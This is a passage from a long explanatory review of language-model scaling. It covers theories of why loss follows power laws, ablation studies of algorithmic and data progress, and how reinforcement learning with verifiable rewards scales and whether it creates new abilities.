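The second measurement is how much uncertainty about the next token remains when the previous n tokens are known. Above its floor, this falls roughly as n^−γ. Substituting n\* for n gives

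L − E ∝ D^(−γ/(2β)).

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, γ was 0.325 and β was 0.88, so the predicted exponent is 0.325/(2 × 0.88) = 0.185. Doubling the usable context takes about 3.4 times as much text and removes 20% of the excess loss. For WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, γ was 0.265 and β was 0.94, so the predicted exponent is 0.141.

Cagnetta and colleagues then trained GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style transformers from scratch on different amounts of text. The observed exponents matched the predictions within the margins of error, except when the fit included the last two of the 12 points for TinyStories. A more detailed test also supported the predictions. They plotted a separate learning curve for each context length, and when they rescaled the curves using only β and γ, nearly all of them fell on a single line.

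The formula has no adjustable constants, but measuring γ requires a trained model because there are far too many possible contexts to count. Cagnetta and colleagues checked that different kinds of model gave consistent values of γ. They also had to assume that a model quickly learns to use everything within its usable context, so that only the context limits its performance. Their experiments supported this assumption for up to 12 preceding tokens.

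This is the most impressive quantitative test of any of these theories, but it covers a small range. The usable context reached only a few tens of tokens, while frontier models train on trillions of tokens with contexts of 100,000 or more. In WikiText, the correlations also weaken at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, so the exponent might change there. The theory applies only when data are the limiting factor and makes no prediction about model size.

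### Power laws without power laws in the data

All these accounts start from some regularity in the data, and the last two need that regularity to be a power law. Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether a power law in the data is necessary. They generated a random network of about 8,000 points, each connected to roughly 13 others, and had a program move randomly from point to point. Each point served as a token, and small transformers learned to predict the next one. Although nothing in these sequences follows a power law, the loss did, with average exponents of 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. Power laws fitted the loss far better than exponential curves.

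If a program estimated the same probabilities just by counting how often each step occurred, its excess loss would also follow a power law, falling as 1/D, because random sampling errors shrink as the sample grows. So a power law alone is weak evidence for any theory, and the exponent is more informative. The transformers' exponent was 0.75, not the 1 that counting would give, and Barkeshli and colleagues do not have a full explanation for it.

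They also made the data gradually more like language. The size exponent was 0.98 for text in which each token depended only on the one before, 0.55 for text generated by a one-layer transformer, and about 0.50 for both text from a two-layer transformer and real web pages. The data exponent changed less, from 0.55 to 0.41. The structure of the data therefore seems to affect the exponents, even if it isn't what makes the curve a power law.

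Barkeshli and colleagues argue that Sharma and Kaplan's geometric theory can't apply to language models, because separate tokens don't form an obvious surface. This objection is not conclusive, because the surface in the theory consists of the vectors inside the network, not the tokens themselves.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, go further and propose that the exponents are fixed. In their view, different text or a different variant of the transformer changes only the coefficients, such as A and B. They identify three sources of excess loss:

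- **Training time.** A function called softmax converts the model's final scores into probabilities. As a prediction approaches certainty, the signal that adjusts the parameters gets weaker, and the loss ends up falling as training time to the power of −1/3. When a model sees each token only once, training time is roughly proportional to D.
- **Width.** A model represents more features than its vectors have dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. The resulting error is inversely proportional to the length of the vectors.
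- **Depth.** Most layers make similar small corrections, and their errors partly average out. This error is inversely proportional to the number of layers.

Doubling both width and depth gives about eight times as many parameters (N) and halves the last two errors, so the loss falls as N^(−1/3). If the exponents for size and data are equal, the best model size grows as the square root of compute, as Hoffmann and colleagues found. Ten times more compute should then remove 32% of the excess loss, close to the 29% from Chinchilla's formula.

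Liu and Gore's formula fitted three families of models well, including Pythia and Chinchilla. When they let the exponent for training time vary, the fitted values for four Pythia models were between 0.31 and 0.37. They left out the models with the least training, which they say is too early for the formula to apply, and they present their idea as a hypothesis that still needs verification. Barkeshli and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with that hypothesis. When they fitted Chinchilla's data separately for each model size, the data exponent varied from about 0.3 to 0.6. In their own experiments on web text, it averaged 0.51 under one training set-up and 0.41 under another.

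### Where the predictions conflict

| Theory | Size exponent | Data exponent | Effect of different text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and Kaplan | at least 4/d | not covered | changes the exponent through d |
| Michaud and colleagues | a | a/(1 + a) | changes both exponents through skill frequencies |
| Cagnetta and colleagues | not covered | γ/(2β), or 0.14 to 0.19 | changes the exponent through β and γ |
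| Liu and Gore | 1/3 | 1/3 | changes only the coefficients |

The disagreement over the data exponent makes a large practical difference. With an exponent of 1/3, halving the excess loss takes 8 times as much text. With Cagnetta and colleagues' values, it takes about 42 times as much for TinyStories and 136 times as much for WikiText. If they are right, developers might also find text with a larger exponent, and the benefit would grow with scale. If Liu and Gore are right, better text would give a fixed advantage, and improving the exponent would require a more basic change to the model or its training.

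Liu and Gore suggest that both could be correct at different stages of training. Early on, a model's predictions are spread over many tokens and the exponent depends on the data. Later the predictions sharpen, and the exponent settles at 1/3. Some of the gap may also come from how the exponents were fitted. Cagnetta and colleagues appear to fit the loss without subtracting a floor, and Barkeshli and colleagues found that omitting that step can make an exponent look less than half its true size.

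Varying only the statistics of the data would be a good way to decide between universality and the theories based on data. In Barkeshli and colleagues' random networks, a setting called κ controls how unevenly the program chooses among connections. Above κ = 1, its choices follow a power law whose steepness depends on κ. Barkeshli and colleagues tried only 0 and 1, and the data exponent barely changed, from 0.75 to 0.74. If the exponent changed as κ was raised further, that would count against universality, whereas a change in only the coefficient would count against the theories based on data.

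Random walks alone would not be enough, though. Liu and Gore's argument requires nearly certain predictions, which are impossible when a program chooses evenly among 13 connections. Cagnetta and colleagues' theory concerns long-range correlations, which these walks lack. Artificial languages with nested grammatical rules would be better, because researchers can vary β and γ independently in them. They could test the proposed reconciliation by training models on a single source of text for much longer and checking whether the exponent rises towards 1/3 as predictions become more certain.

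### Is a general theory on the way?

Simon, Michaud and 12 colleagues argue that such disputes are part of an emerging science, which they call "learning mechanics" by analogy with the branches of physics that explain motion in terms of forces. They cite five kinds of progress: simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly, limiting cases such as infinitely wide networks, simple empirical laws, methods for separating the effects of training settings, and behaviour that recurs across very different systems.

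The best argument that a theory of deep learning is possible is that neural networks are unusually easy to study. Researchers know the exact rule that updates a network, and they can record every parameter at every step and repeat any experiment. The obstacle is that billions of parameters interact, but physics has often dealt with that kind of complexity by describing averages. Theory has also followed technology before, since engineers built working steam engines before anyone had a theory of heat.

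Simon and colleagues themselves give reasons to doubt this optimism. They describe current understanding as "primitive" and say that theory plays little part in everyday practice, despite decades of work. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* notes that proofs that training will succeed assume certain conditions, but real networks often succeed when those conditions are violated, so the proofs can't fully explain why training works.

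Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that the power law in N might disappear if developers found the best possible training method for each model size. Small models often do badly because training fails to find good parameters, even though good parameters exist. If the power law did disappear, scaling laws would be facts about current training methods, and a theory of them could become obsolete when the methods improve.

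Cagnetta and colleagues' result seems to be the best evidence for the optimists, because it shows that theory can predict an exponent for real text. But experiments give some support to each of four theories with different mechanisms, which suggests that the field is still some way from a settled explanation of even this one regularity.

### What a complete theory would explain

If one of these theories were fully correct, researchers could calculate a base model's loss from the text and the network's design. They would also know where the curve bends and whether better data could steepen it, which would help them plan training runs. But the theory would explain only the average loss. Simon and colleagues say explicitly that they are looking for coarse statistics, not a description of everything a network does. The theory also wouldn't automatically extend to reinforcement learning. Sharma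 and Kaplan noted that theirs is difficult to apply there because the data change as the model learns.

Loss weights every token equally, so a rarely needed skill barely affects it, even if the skill is important. Suppose recognising a dangerous kind of software flaw matters in one prediction in a million, and lacking that skill adds 2 to the loss on that prediction. Learning it lowers the average loss by only 0.000002. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work in which separating the loss by groups of examples revealed sudden improvements that the average had hidden.

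The quantization model comes closest to connecting loss with abilities. Michaud and colleagues suggest that someone could forecast when a skill will appear by knowing how often it helps to predict the training text. Researchers would first have to identify the skill and find where in the text it helps, and the theory includes no method for either.

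## Experiments that change one ingredient of pretraining at a time

In an ablation, researchers remove or replace one component of the training recipe, retrain the model and measure the difference. Scaling experiments instead keep the recipe fixed and vary the compute. Researchers usually express the result of an ablation as a compute-efficiency gain, the factor by which an improvement cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. If the old version needs 3 × 10^15 FLOP to reach a given loss and the new one needs 2 × 10^15, the gain is 1.5.

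In principle, enough ablations would show where progress came from. A statistical study by Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. If so, models retrained without the inventions of those years should need more compute to perform as well, and the increase should account for most of that factor.

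### Small gains from most inventions

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) swapped modern components of a 3.6-million-parameter transformer for older ones, training on 20 tokens per parameter. They retuned the learning rate after each swap and compared the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3. A model with that loss is very weak, about as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing evenly among 200.

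| Change | Compute-efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| Newer activation function (the nonlinear step in each layer's small network) | 1.17 |
| Rotary position encoding (a way of representing word order) instead of the original one | 1.44 |
| Rescaling the vectors before each step in a layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| Newer learning-rate schedule | under 1.05 |
| AdamW optimiser, which adapts the step size to each parameter, instead of plain gradient descent (SGD) | 1.87 |

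The gains also overlapped. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four changes to the transformer at once, multiplying the separate results predicted a gain of 3.43, but the actual gain was only 1.33. The measurement is rough, since the actual gain was 2.7 when they compared individual training runs instead of fitted curves. Their explanation is that the parts of a modern model work well together, and a single old part does worse in a modern model than it did in the old design. Ablations that change one thing at a time can therefore exaggerate how much each invention contributed.

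Some inventions were too difficult to test on such a small model, including mixture of experts, in which only part of the network processes each token. Gundlach and colleagues estimated its gain at about a factor of 2 from published comparisons. Their own ablations accounted for a factor of less than 10, and the literature for less than another 10. Together these explain a factor of less than 100, which leaves most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

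### Gains that grow with scale

They found a likely explanation by comparing designs at several sizes. Before the transformer, the best language models were recurrent networks, usually long short-term memory networks (LSTMs). An LSTM reads one token at a time and has to keep everything it will need later in a fixed-size summary. The modern transformer was 6.28 times as efficient as the LSTM at a loss of 5.3, and 26 times as efficient at a loss of 4.4.

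The gap widens because the two scaling curves have different slopes. With C as compute and a floor of 1.9, the fitted curves are

transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^−0.093

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^−0.067.

Setting the two losses equal gives the compute that an LSTM would need to match a given transformer. Dividing this by the transformer's compute, C, gives the gain, which grows as C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or C^0.39. Every tenfold increase in C multiplies the gain by about 2.4.

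| Compute used to train the transformer | Compute an LSTM would need | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 FLOP | 6 × 10^15 FLOP | 6 |
| 10^17 FLOP | 4 × 10^18 FLOP | 37 |
| 10^20 FLOP | 5 × 10^22 FLOP | 540 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 8 × 10^26 FLOP | 7,900 |

The transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with compute, even when the transformer itself doesn't change. Suppose a developer adopted the transformer in 2017 and afterwards only bought more compute. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the developer's methods would seem to improve by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with an ordinary transformer. Some of the progress that statistical studies attribute to better algorithms may therefore come from more compute.

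The other change whose benefit depends on scale is the switch from Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla's on how to divide compute between model size and text. Kaplan's advice led to training on too little text, and the shortage worsened as compute budgets grew, so correcting it helped more at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from Chinchilla's published formula rather than from experiments. They got a factor of almost 10 at 2 × 10^23 FLOP, their estimate of the frontier in 2025.

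At that scale, the estimated total gain is 21,400-fold, the product of 846 for the move from LSTMs to transformers trained on Kaplan's advice, nearly 10 for the rebalancing, and the remainder for everything else. Because gains multiply, their shares are calculated from logarithms, and the two large changes account for 91% of the total. For 2012 to 2023, the total is 6,930-fold and the share is 89%. The innovations that work equally well at every size contributed only about a tenth.

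### Testing the extrapolation

The large numbers are all extrapolations. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the experiments covered roughly 10^13 to 10^18 FLOP, and less than 10^17 for the LSTMs, so the result depends on extending the curves by at least five orders of magnitude. Even the gain of 26 seems to be partly extrapolated. According to the published fit, an LSTM would need about 8 × 10^17 FLOP to reach a loss of 4.4, which is more than was used to train any of the LSTMs.

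The curves fit the data points closely, but a small error in slope makes an enormous difference when they are extrapolated this far. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction. The total for 2023 ranged from 485 to 35,860 when they held the loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, and from 17 to 2.16 million when they held the coefficients fixed instead. The paper also gives two central estimates for 2023, 6,930 in the main text and 3,360 in the sensitivity analysis.

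There is reason to suspect that the slopes would change. Chinchilla's loss fell as C^−0.154, much faster than the C^−0.093 of the small transformers, though the text and tokens were different. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. Both designs were trained on passages of 128 tokens, but the error signal in the LSTM travelled back through only 32 of them. This may have put the LSTM at a disadvantage, because it makes it harder to learn what to remember for longer than 32 tokens.

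A separate problem is that the Chinchilla calculation uses the original constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues corrected. With the corrected constants, the gain at 2 × 10^23 FLOP is about 5 instead of 9 or 10. Using them would not change the total, because Gundlach and colleagues obtained the rebalancing step by splitting up a gain they had already estimated. It would only attribute more of that gain to the transformer.

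The finding that transformers have a steeper scaling curve than LSTMs seems much more reliable than the figure of 21,400. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study of speech models that found the same pattern, although a study of translation models found little difference between designs. A steeper curve is also plausible because an LSTM's fixed-size summary of earlier text should limit it more as models learn to use longer passages. The results also fit at least one theory of scaling, Liu and Gore's, which predicts that variants of the transformer share an exponent. The modern transformer's exponent was 0.093, close to the 0.089 of the version with four older parts.

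One larger experiment could test the extrapolation fairly cheaply. If the fitted curves hold, an LSTM trained with 10^20 FLOP should do no better than a transformer trained with about 10^18. If the LSTM did much better, the transformer's estimated share of past progress would shrink considerably.

### Do other innovations depend on scale?

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues proposed dividing innovations into compute-independent ones, which help at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help little or even do harm until models are large. They trained versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each.

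| Change to the baseline | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus FlashAttention (a faster way of computing attention) | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention, which saves memory | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention, which skips many earlier tokens | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Sanderson and colleagues classified the changes in the first three rows as compute-independent and those in the last two as compute-dependent. As they predicted, the gains from the last two grew with model size. But the combined gain from the first three fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, which suggests that these changes also depend on scale, though in the opposite direction. The experiments used only two model sizes and stopped training long before the models converged, so it's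 hard to say whether either trend would continue.

The published figures are also inconsistent. In the larger model, both multi-query and sparse attention ended with a lower loss than the baseline, so by the paper's definition their gains should be at least 1, not the published 0.93 and 0.96. If the losses are right, the case for scale dependence is somewhat stronger than the table suggests.

The very large gains in the paper come from the literature. It credits the transformer with a factor of 20 to 50, based on translation results from 2017, and mixture of experts with a factor of 7 to 11. The paper's own experiments didn't include either change. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a factor of only about 2 for mixture of experts, and they found that papers proposing an invention generally report larger gains than later papers that use it as a point of comparison. *How fast can algorithms advance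 capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a summary by one of Sanderson's co-authors, suggests that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain, but most of that rests on these literature estimates.

If the most valuable inventions do need scale, developers with little compute may overlook them, because an idea that helps a large model can look useless in a small one. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* adds that past rates of algorithmic progress may then be a poor guide to the future, because they were measured while compute was growing quickly. Progress might slow if that growth stopped.

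### Why optimisers need fair comparisons

Ablations that compare optimisers can easily mislead. Researchers long believed that SGD was far worse than Adam for training transformers. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, SGD did perform very badly when each step processed more than 128 passages of text. With 64 passages and settings that another group had recommended for SGD, the gap shrank to a factor of 1.87 and hardly changed with scale. Much of SGD's poor reputation may therefore come from comparisons that used the wrong settings for it.

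New optimisers can also look better than they are because the baseline is poorly tuned. Their inventors have more reason to use compute on tuning the new method than the old one. In a controlled comparison from 2025, Wen and colleagues found that the claimed speed-ups over AdamW shrank when every method was tuned fairly, and shrank further in larger models. Frontier developers may therefore see a promising result in small tests but gain little from it in a full training run.

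### Experiments on data quality

All these ablations kept the training text the same. In a filtering experiment, researchers select text from a large collection in different ways and train a separate copy of the same model on each selection, using the same procedure. They compare the models on benchmarks rather than by loss, because a model trained on encyclopaedia articles will predict encyclopaedia articles well.

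DataComp-LM, a large comparison of this kind from 2024, used training runs of 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP, far more than most of the ablations above. According to Gundlach and colleagues, it claimed a tenfold compute-efficiency gain for its own filtered dataset, while most common web datasets were within a factor of three of one another.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) extended the method to vary both the data and the model, training every combination of one published model recipe and one public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025. The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on a much wider collection of web pages, filtered by a program trained to predict which text will improve a model. With 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data gave a gain of 12.0 on ten fairly easy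 benchmarks, compared with 3.7 from six years of better model recipes.

The essay describes the two gains as mostly independent, because adding a data effect to a model effect explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. But if the compute gains were independent, changing both should give a gain of 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44-fold. The measured joint gain was 1.57-fold a year, which compounds to only about 15-fold over six years. Better data and better models seem to have overlapping benefits, much like the components in Gundlach and colleagues' ablations, so neither has a definite share of the joint gain.

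The result also depends on the test. Models trained on the Pile, a dataset that includes patents, legal opinions, program code and scientific papers, scored much lower than models trained on the older OpenWebText. But the benchmarks were mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, and none of them rewarded knowledge of patents. Data selected by modern filters may have an advantage on such benchmarks if the text the filters favour resembles exam questions.

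Model improvements could matter more, relative to data, at larger scale. Poor text takes up capacity that a small model needs, but a large model can probably spare it, and strict filtering may leave too little text for a long training run. Many model improvements are also meant to keep large runs stable or make long contexts practical, so they bring almost no benefit to a run of 10^19 FLOP. The experiment is good evidence that data mattered more than model improvements for small models on simple tests, but much weaker evidence about frontier models.

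### Is most algorithmic progress really data progress?

Beren (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, made the broader claim that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better data. The case, as Epoch AI summarises it, is that developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text, and that they spend billions of dollars on data. Synthetic text can be very efficient when a stronger model produces it. DistilBERT, an early model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of its abilities and took only 3% as much compute to train. (This leaves out the compute that had gone into BERT.)

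Epoch AI adds that models improved over the past year even though training compute grew little, which better data could explain but scale-dependent algorithms could not. It isn't fully convinced that better data is the explanation, because some statistical studies that try to exclude imitation and synthetic data still find very fast progress. Beren also thinks algorithms have recently begun to contribute more, through new forms of attention, new optimisers and reinforcement learning.

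Gundlach and colleagues found that most inventions gave small gains, but one of the paper's co-authors has said that they do not claim data accounts for the rest, and certainly not that it explains the growth of abilities in general. Some readers had taken the result as support for the data explanation, including the writer of a LessWrong post that shared Beren's essay under the same title, *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*. The writer added a correction after the co-author replied.

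The reply is right that the experiment can't show the effect of better data, because every model in it trained on the same dataset. The gap between 6,930 and 22,000 is only a factor of about 3, and tokenisers or many small inventions could account for it as easily as data could. Both numbers also refer to loss, while better data mainly improves performance on tasks. The transformer could therefore explain most of the improvement in loss while data explains most of the improvement on benchmarks.

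Dividing a real improvement among its causes leaves much room for judgment. *Nanochat*, a small open project, matches GPT-2 for about $73 of computing, down from roughly $43,000 in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests splitting this factor of 600 into 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for more efficient use of the chips and 8 for better data, but describes these as a non-expert's rough guesses. Many other combinations would multiply to the same total, and only ablations could show which is right.

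### Have models become better at learning from data?

*The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) goes further than Beren, arguing that models have made little progress in sample efficiency (how much data they need to become competent at something) and that developers have mainly given them more and better data. It estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens before adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Models still seem to need a lot of data for each new skill after pretraining, and developers hire hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for tasks as narrow as formatting a document.

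According to the essay, the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, far too little to store anything like the parameters of a frontier model. This is the essay's reply to the common objection that humans also benefit from billions of years of evolution. Evolution could still have supplied a good learning procedure, but that would support the essay's point that models lack one.

Another objection is that larger models learn more from each token, so they might catch up with people as they grow. The Chinchilla formula limits how much growth can help. When a model has the best size for its compute budget, the size term and the data term add similar amounts to the loss. Making the model infinitely large would remove only the size term, so the data term could rise by a factor of 1.8 for the same loss. The model could then train on about 8.5 times less text with the published constants, or about 7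 times less with Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected constants. Both savings are far smaller than the gap between models and people, which is a factor of at least 50,000.

However, this limit applies only to the usual way of training. Kim and colleagues estimated that stronger weight decay and averaging could reduce the data needed by a factor of five. Until recently, developers had plenty of text and too little compute, so they had little reason to use methods that need less text but more compute. Sample efficiency may have improved slowly partly because developers were focused on other goals.

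The ablations also suggest some progress in reducing how much text models need. When the ratio of tokens to parameters is fixed, the amount of text grows as the square root of compute, so a model that needs 26 times less compute also needs about 5 times less text. By this measure, the transformer was a substantial improvement over the LSTM. The 3.7-fold gain in compute efficiency from model recipes since 2019 means that a model needs slightly more than half as much text as before. This saving is real, but small compared with the difference between how much text models and people need.

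The essay's other evidence is less direct. The essay argues that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months because competitors can copy data by querying a model, while training tricks are harder to copy. But many developers publish their training methods, and these spread quickly too. Heavy spending on expert examples also doesn't show that models couldn't learn from fewer, because developers can afford to pay for far more than the minimum if a skill will be used in billions of conversations.

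## Experiments on reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

When the pretraining text contains too few examples of a skill, developers often pay experts to write more. In mathematics and programming, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is a cheaper source of examples, because the model learns from its own attempts and a program checks them.

### How the training works

A common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each attempt with the model's other attempts at the same problem. An attempt earns a reward r of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Its score is then

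score = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose the model tries a problem eight times and succeeds twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct attempt scores (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one scores (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Training adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the two correct attempts more likely and those in the six wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these scores. The updated model then attempts new problems, and the cycle repeats thousands of times.

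The score applies to the whole attempt, so a useless detour in a correct solution gets the same +1.73 as the step that solved the problem. Useful steps become distinguishable only over many attempts, because they appear more often in successes than in failures.

A single success among eight attempts scores +2.65, so rare successes are strongly reinforced. But if all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time succeeds at least once in only 15% of groups of eight, so the method works best on problems that the model can already solve fairly often.

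Two other parts of the method keep the changes small. Clipping stops an update from pushing a token's probability any further once it has changed by a set proportion, and a penalty discourages large differences between the model and an earlier version of it.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, clearly demonstrated the effect of reinforcement learning on a base model without the usual training on example answers. During training, the model, called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, made 16 attempts at each question, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct and in the required format. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, its average score with a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised the score to 86.7%.

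The model's chains of thought also grew steadily longer. It began to check its work and try alternative approaches, although no one had given it examples of either. After 8,200 training steps, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens, and both the score and the average length jumped. Some of the improvement therefore came from reasoning for longer, but the before-and-after scores don't show how much.

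DeepSeek-R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and the model was weak at writing and general questions. To fix these problems, DeepSeek added example answers and further stages of training, which produced the better-known DeepSeek-R1.

### Spending more compute on each answer

Researchers had known since 2022 that models often do better when they write out intermediate steps, even if the only instruction to do so is "Let's think step by step". Researchers later found that sampling many answers and taking the most common one also helps, as does sampling until an answer passes a check. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, combined long chains of thought with reinforcement learning that taught the model to use them. Both gave developers new ways to use compute while OpenAI's pretraining loss was roughly flat.

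The effects of reinforcement learning and longer reasoning are hard to separate because training changes how long a model reasons. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model first trained with a limit of 8,000 tokens per attempt. Within 500 steps of its developers raising the limit to 16,000, its average attempt grew from 4,000 to about 6,500 tokens and its AIME 2024 score rose from 55% to 62%. Attempt length and score then levelled off.

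### How performance grows with training compute

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) looked for a reinforcement learning counterpart to the scaling laws of pretraining. Their experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics chip), mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. They held back 1,000 of about 53,000 mathematics problems for testing and measured the share of correct answers every 100 training steps.

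Loss can keep falling slowly over many orders of magnitude, but a pass rate can't exceed 100%. Khatri and colleagues therefore fitted an S-shaped curve,

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where R is the pass rate after training compute C, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute that achieves half of the possible gain, and B is the steepness. Their best recipe had a B of about 2, which gives the following pattern.

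| Training compute | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| Half of C_mid | 20% |
| C_mid | 50% |
| Twice C_mid | 80% |
| Four times C_mid | 94% |
| Eight times C_mid | 98% |

Quadrupling compute in the middle of the curve produces 60% of the recipe's maximum possible gain, but doubling it near the top adds almost nothing.

The best recipe had a ceiling of 0.61, give or take about 0.02, and several published recipes had lower ceilings. Some methods that looked better early in training also had lower ceilings, so researchers who compared methods only briefly could pick the wrong one. Small technical details sometimes mattered a lot. For example, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling of an early version of the recipe from 0.52 to 0.61.

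The ceiling of 0.61 applies only to one model, recipe and set of problems. Allowing longer reasoning slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

Khatri and colleagues tested the formula by fitting it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and predicting the next 50,000. The prediction was accurate, but it extrapolated by only a factor of two, far less than the Chinchilla run did for pretraining. The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems.

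In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) also tried predicting performance on other benchmarks. They fitted both the S-curve and a straight line in the logarithm of compute to the first 200 steps of two runs, then compared them with the results up to step 350. Both formulas fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly. After that, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the model trained on mathematics and code levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Forecasts were less reliable for coding and planning than for mathematics.

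Cheng and colleagues cite Meta's report that its Muse Spark model improved in a straight line with the logarithm of training steps. A short stretch of an S-curve also looks nearly straight, so a good straight-line fit can't show whether a ceiling is near. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that, for agents in the survival game Craftax, no single straight line described the best achievable performance throughout training. It argues that scaling laws don't exist for arbitrary reinforcement learning tasks.

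### Is more training worth the compute?

The philosopher Toby Ord used benchmark results from OpenAI's reasoning models to argue that reinforcement learning scales poorly. In *How well does reinforcement learning scale?*, he estimates that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. If performance rises with the logarithm of both, ten times more reinforcement learning compute improves performance only as much as about 3.2 times more reasoning per answer.

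Ord attributes the rapid gains of recent years to reinforcement learning having started with very little compute. According to Khatri and colleagues, reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero used only 3.75% as much compute as pretraining. A developer could easily afford to increase that amount tenfold, which would raise total training compute by about a third, but a 10,000-fold increase would multiply the total by about 360. OpenAI had already used more than ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on o3 as on o1. Ord concludes that most further gains from reinforcement learning will require longer reasoning, which makes each use of the model more expensive.

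In a reply, Epoch AI's *how persistent is the inference cost burden* agrees that using more inference compute is often the cheaper option for tasks a model can already solve that way. But it notes that there is little data on reinforcement learning and that the methods have probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. The price of reaching a given level of ability also falls quickly, so reasoning that is expensive now may become cheaper.

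Khatri and colleagues' results are another reason not to treat Ord's ratio as constant. On an S-curve, the value of more training depends on how close the model is to its ceiling, and a better recipe or a larger model moves the whole curve. Ord's ratio also leaves out how often people use the model. A developer pays for training once, so even inefficient training can be worthwhile if it shortens billions of answers.

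Epoch AI's other objection is that reinforcement learning lets models do tasks that no amount of inference compute would have made possible. If so, Ord's comparison does not apply to those tasks. Whether reinforcement learning does this is one of the most disputed questions about it.

### Does the training create abilities or elicit them?

Researchers usually study this question with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts,

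pass@k = 1 − 0.98^k,

which is 2% for one attempt, 28% for 16 and 99.4% for 256. A model can therefore look incapable when it has one try, even though it finds the solution almost every time when it has a few hundred.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better when given one attempt per problem. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the original models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In another experiment, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share solved at least once in 256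 attempts fell.

An invented example shows how training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a model initially solves each of 100 problems in 2% of attempts. After training, it solves 70 of them in 90% of attempts and never solves the other 30. Its pass@1 has risen from 2% to 63%, but its pass@256 has fallen from 99% to 70%. GRPO can produce this pattern because a problem provides no training signal when every sampled answer in its group fails, while updates from other problems may make its rare correct solutions even less likely.

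With large values of k, a model might reach the right answer by lucky guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would have a 23% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems. The original model produced at least one valid solution for five of the six AIME problems that they could judge clearly. The pattern was the same in programming, where passing every test by luck is almost impossible.

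One group of researchers concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. In contrast, training a small model to imitate a stronger one raised pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k tries, at every k they tested. The stronger model could supply some solutions that the original model could not have sampled in any realistic number of tries.

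### Evidence for new abilities

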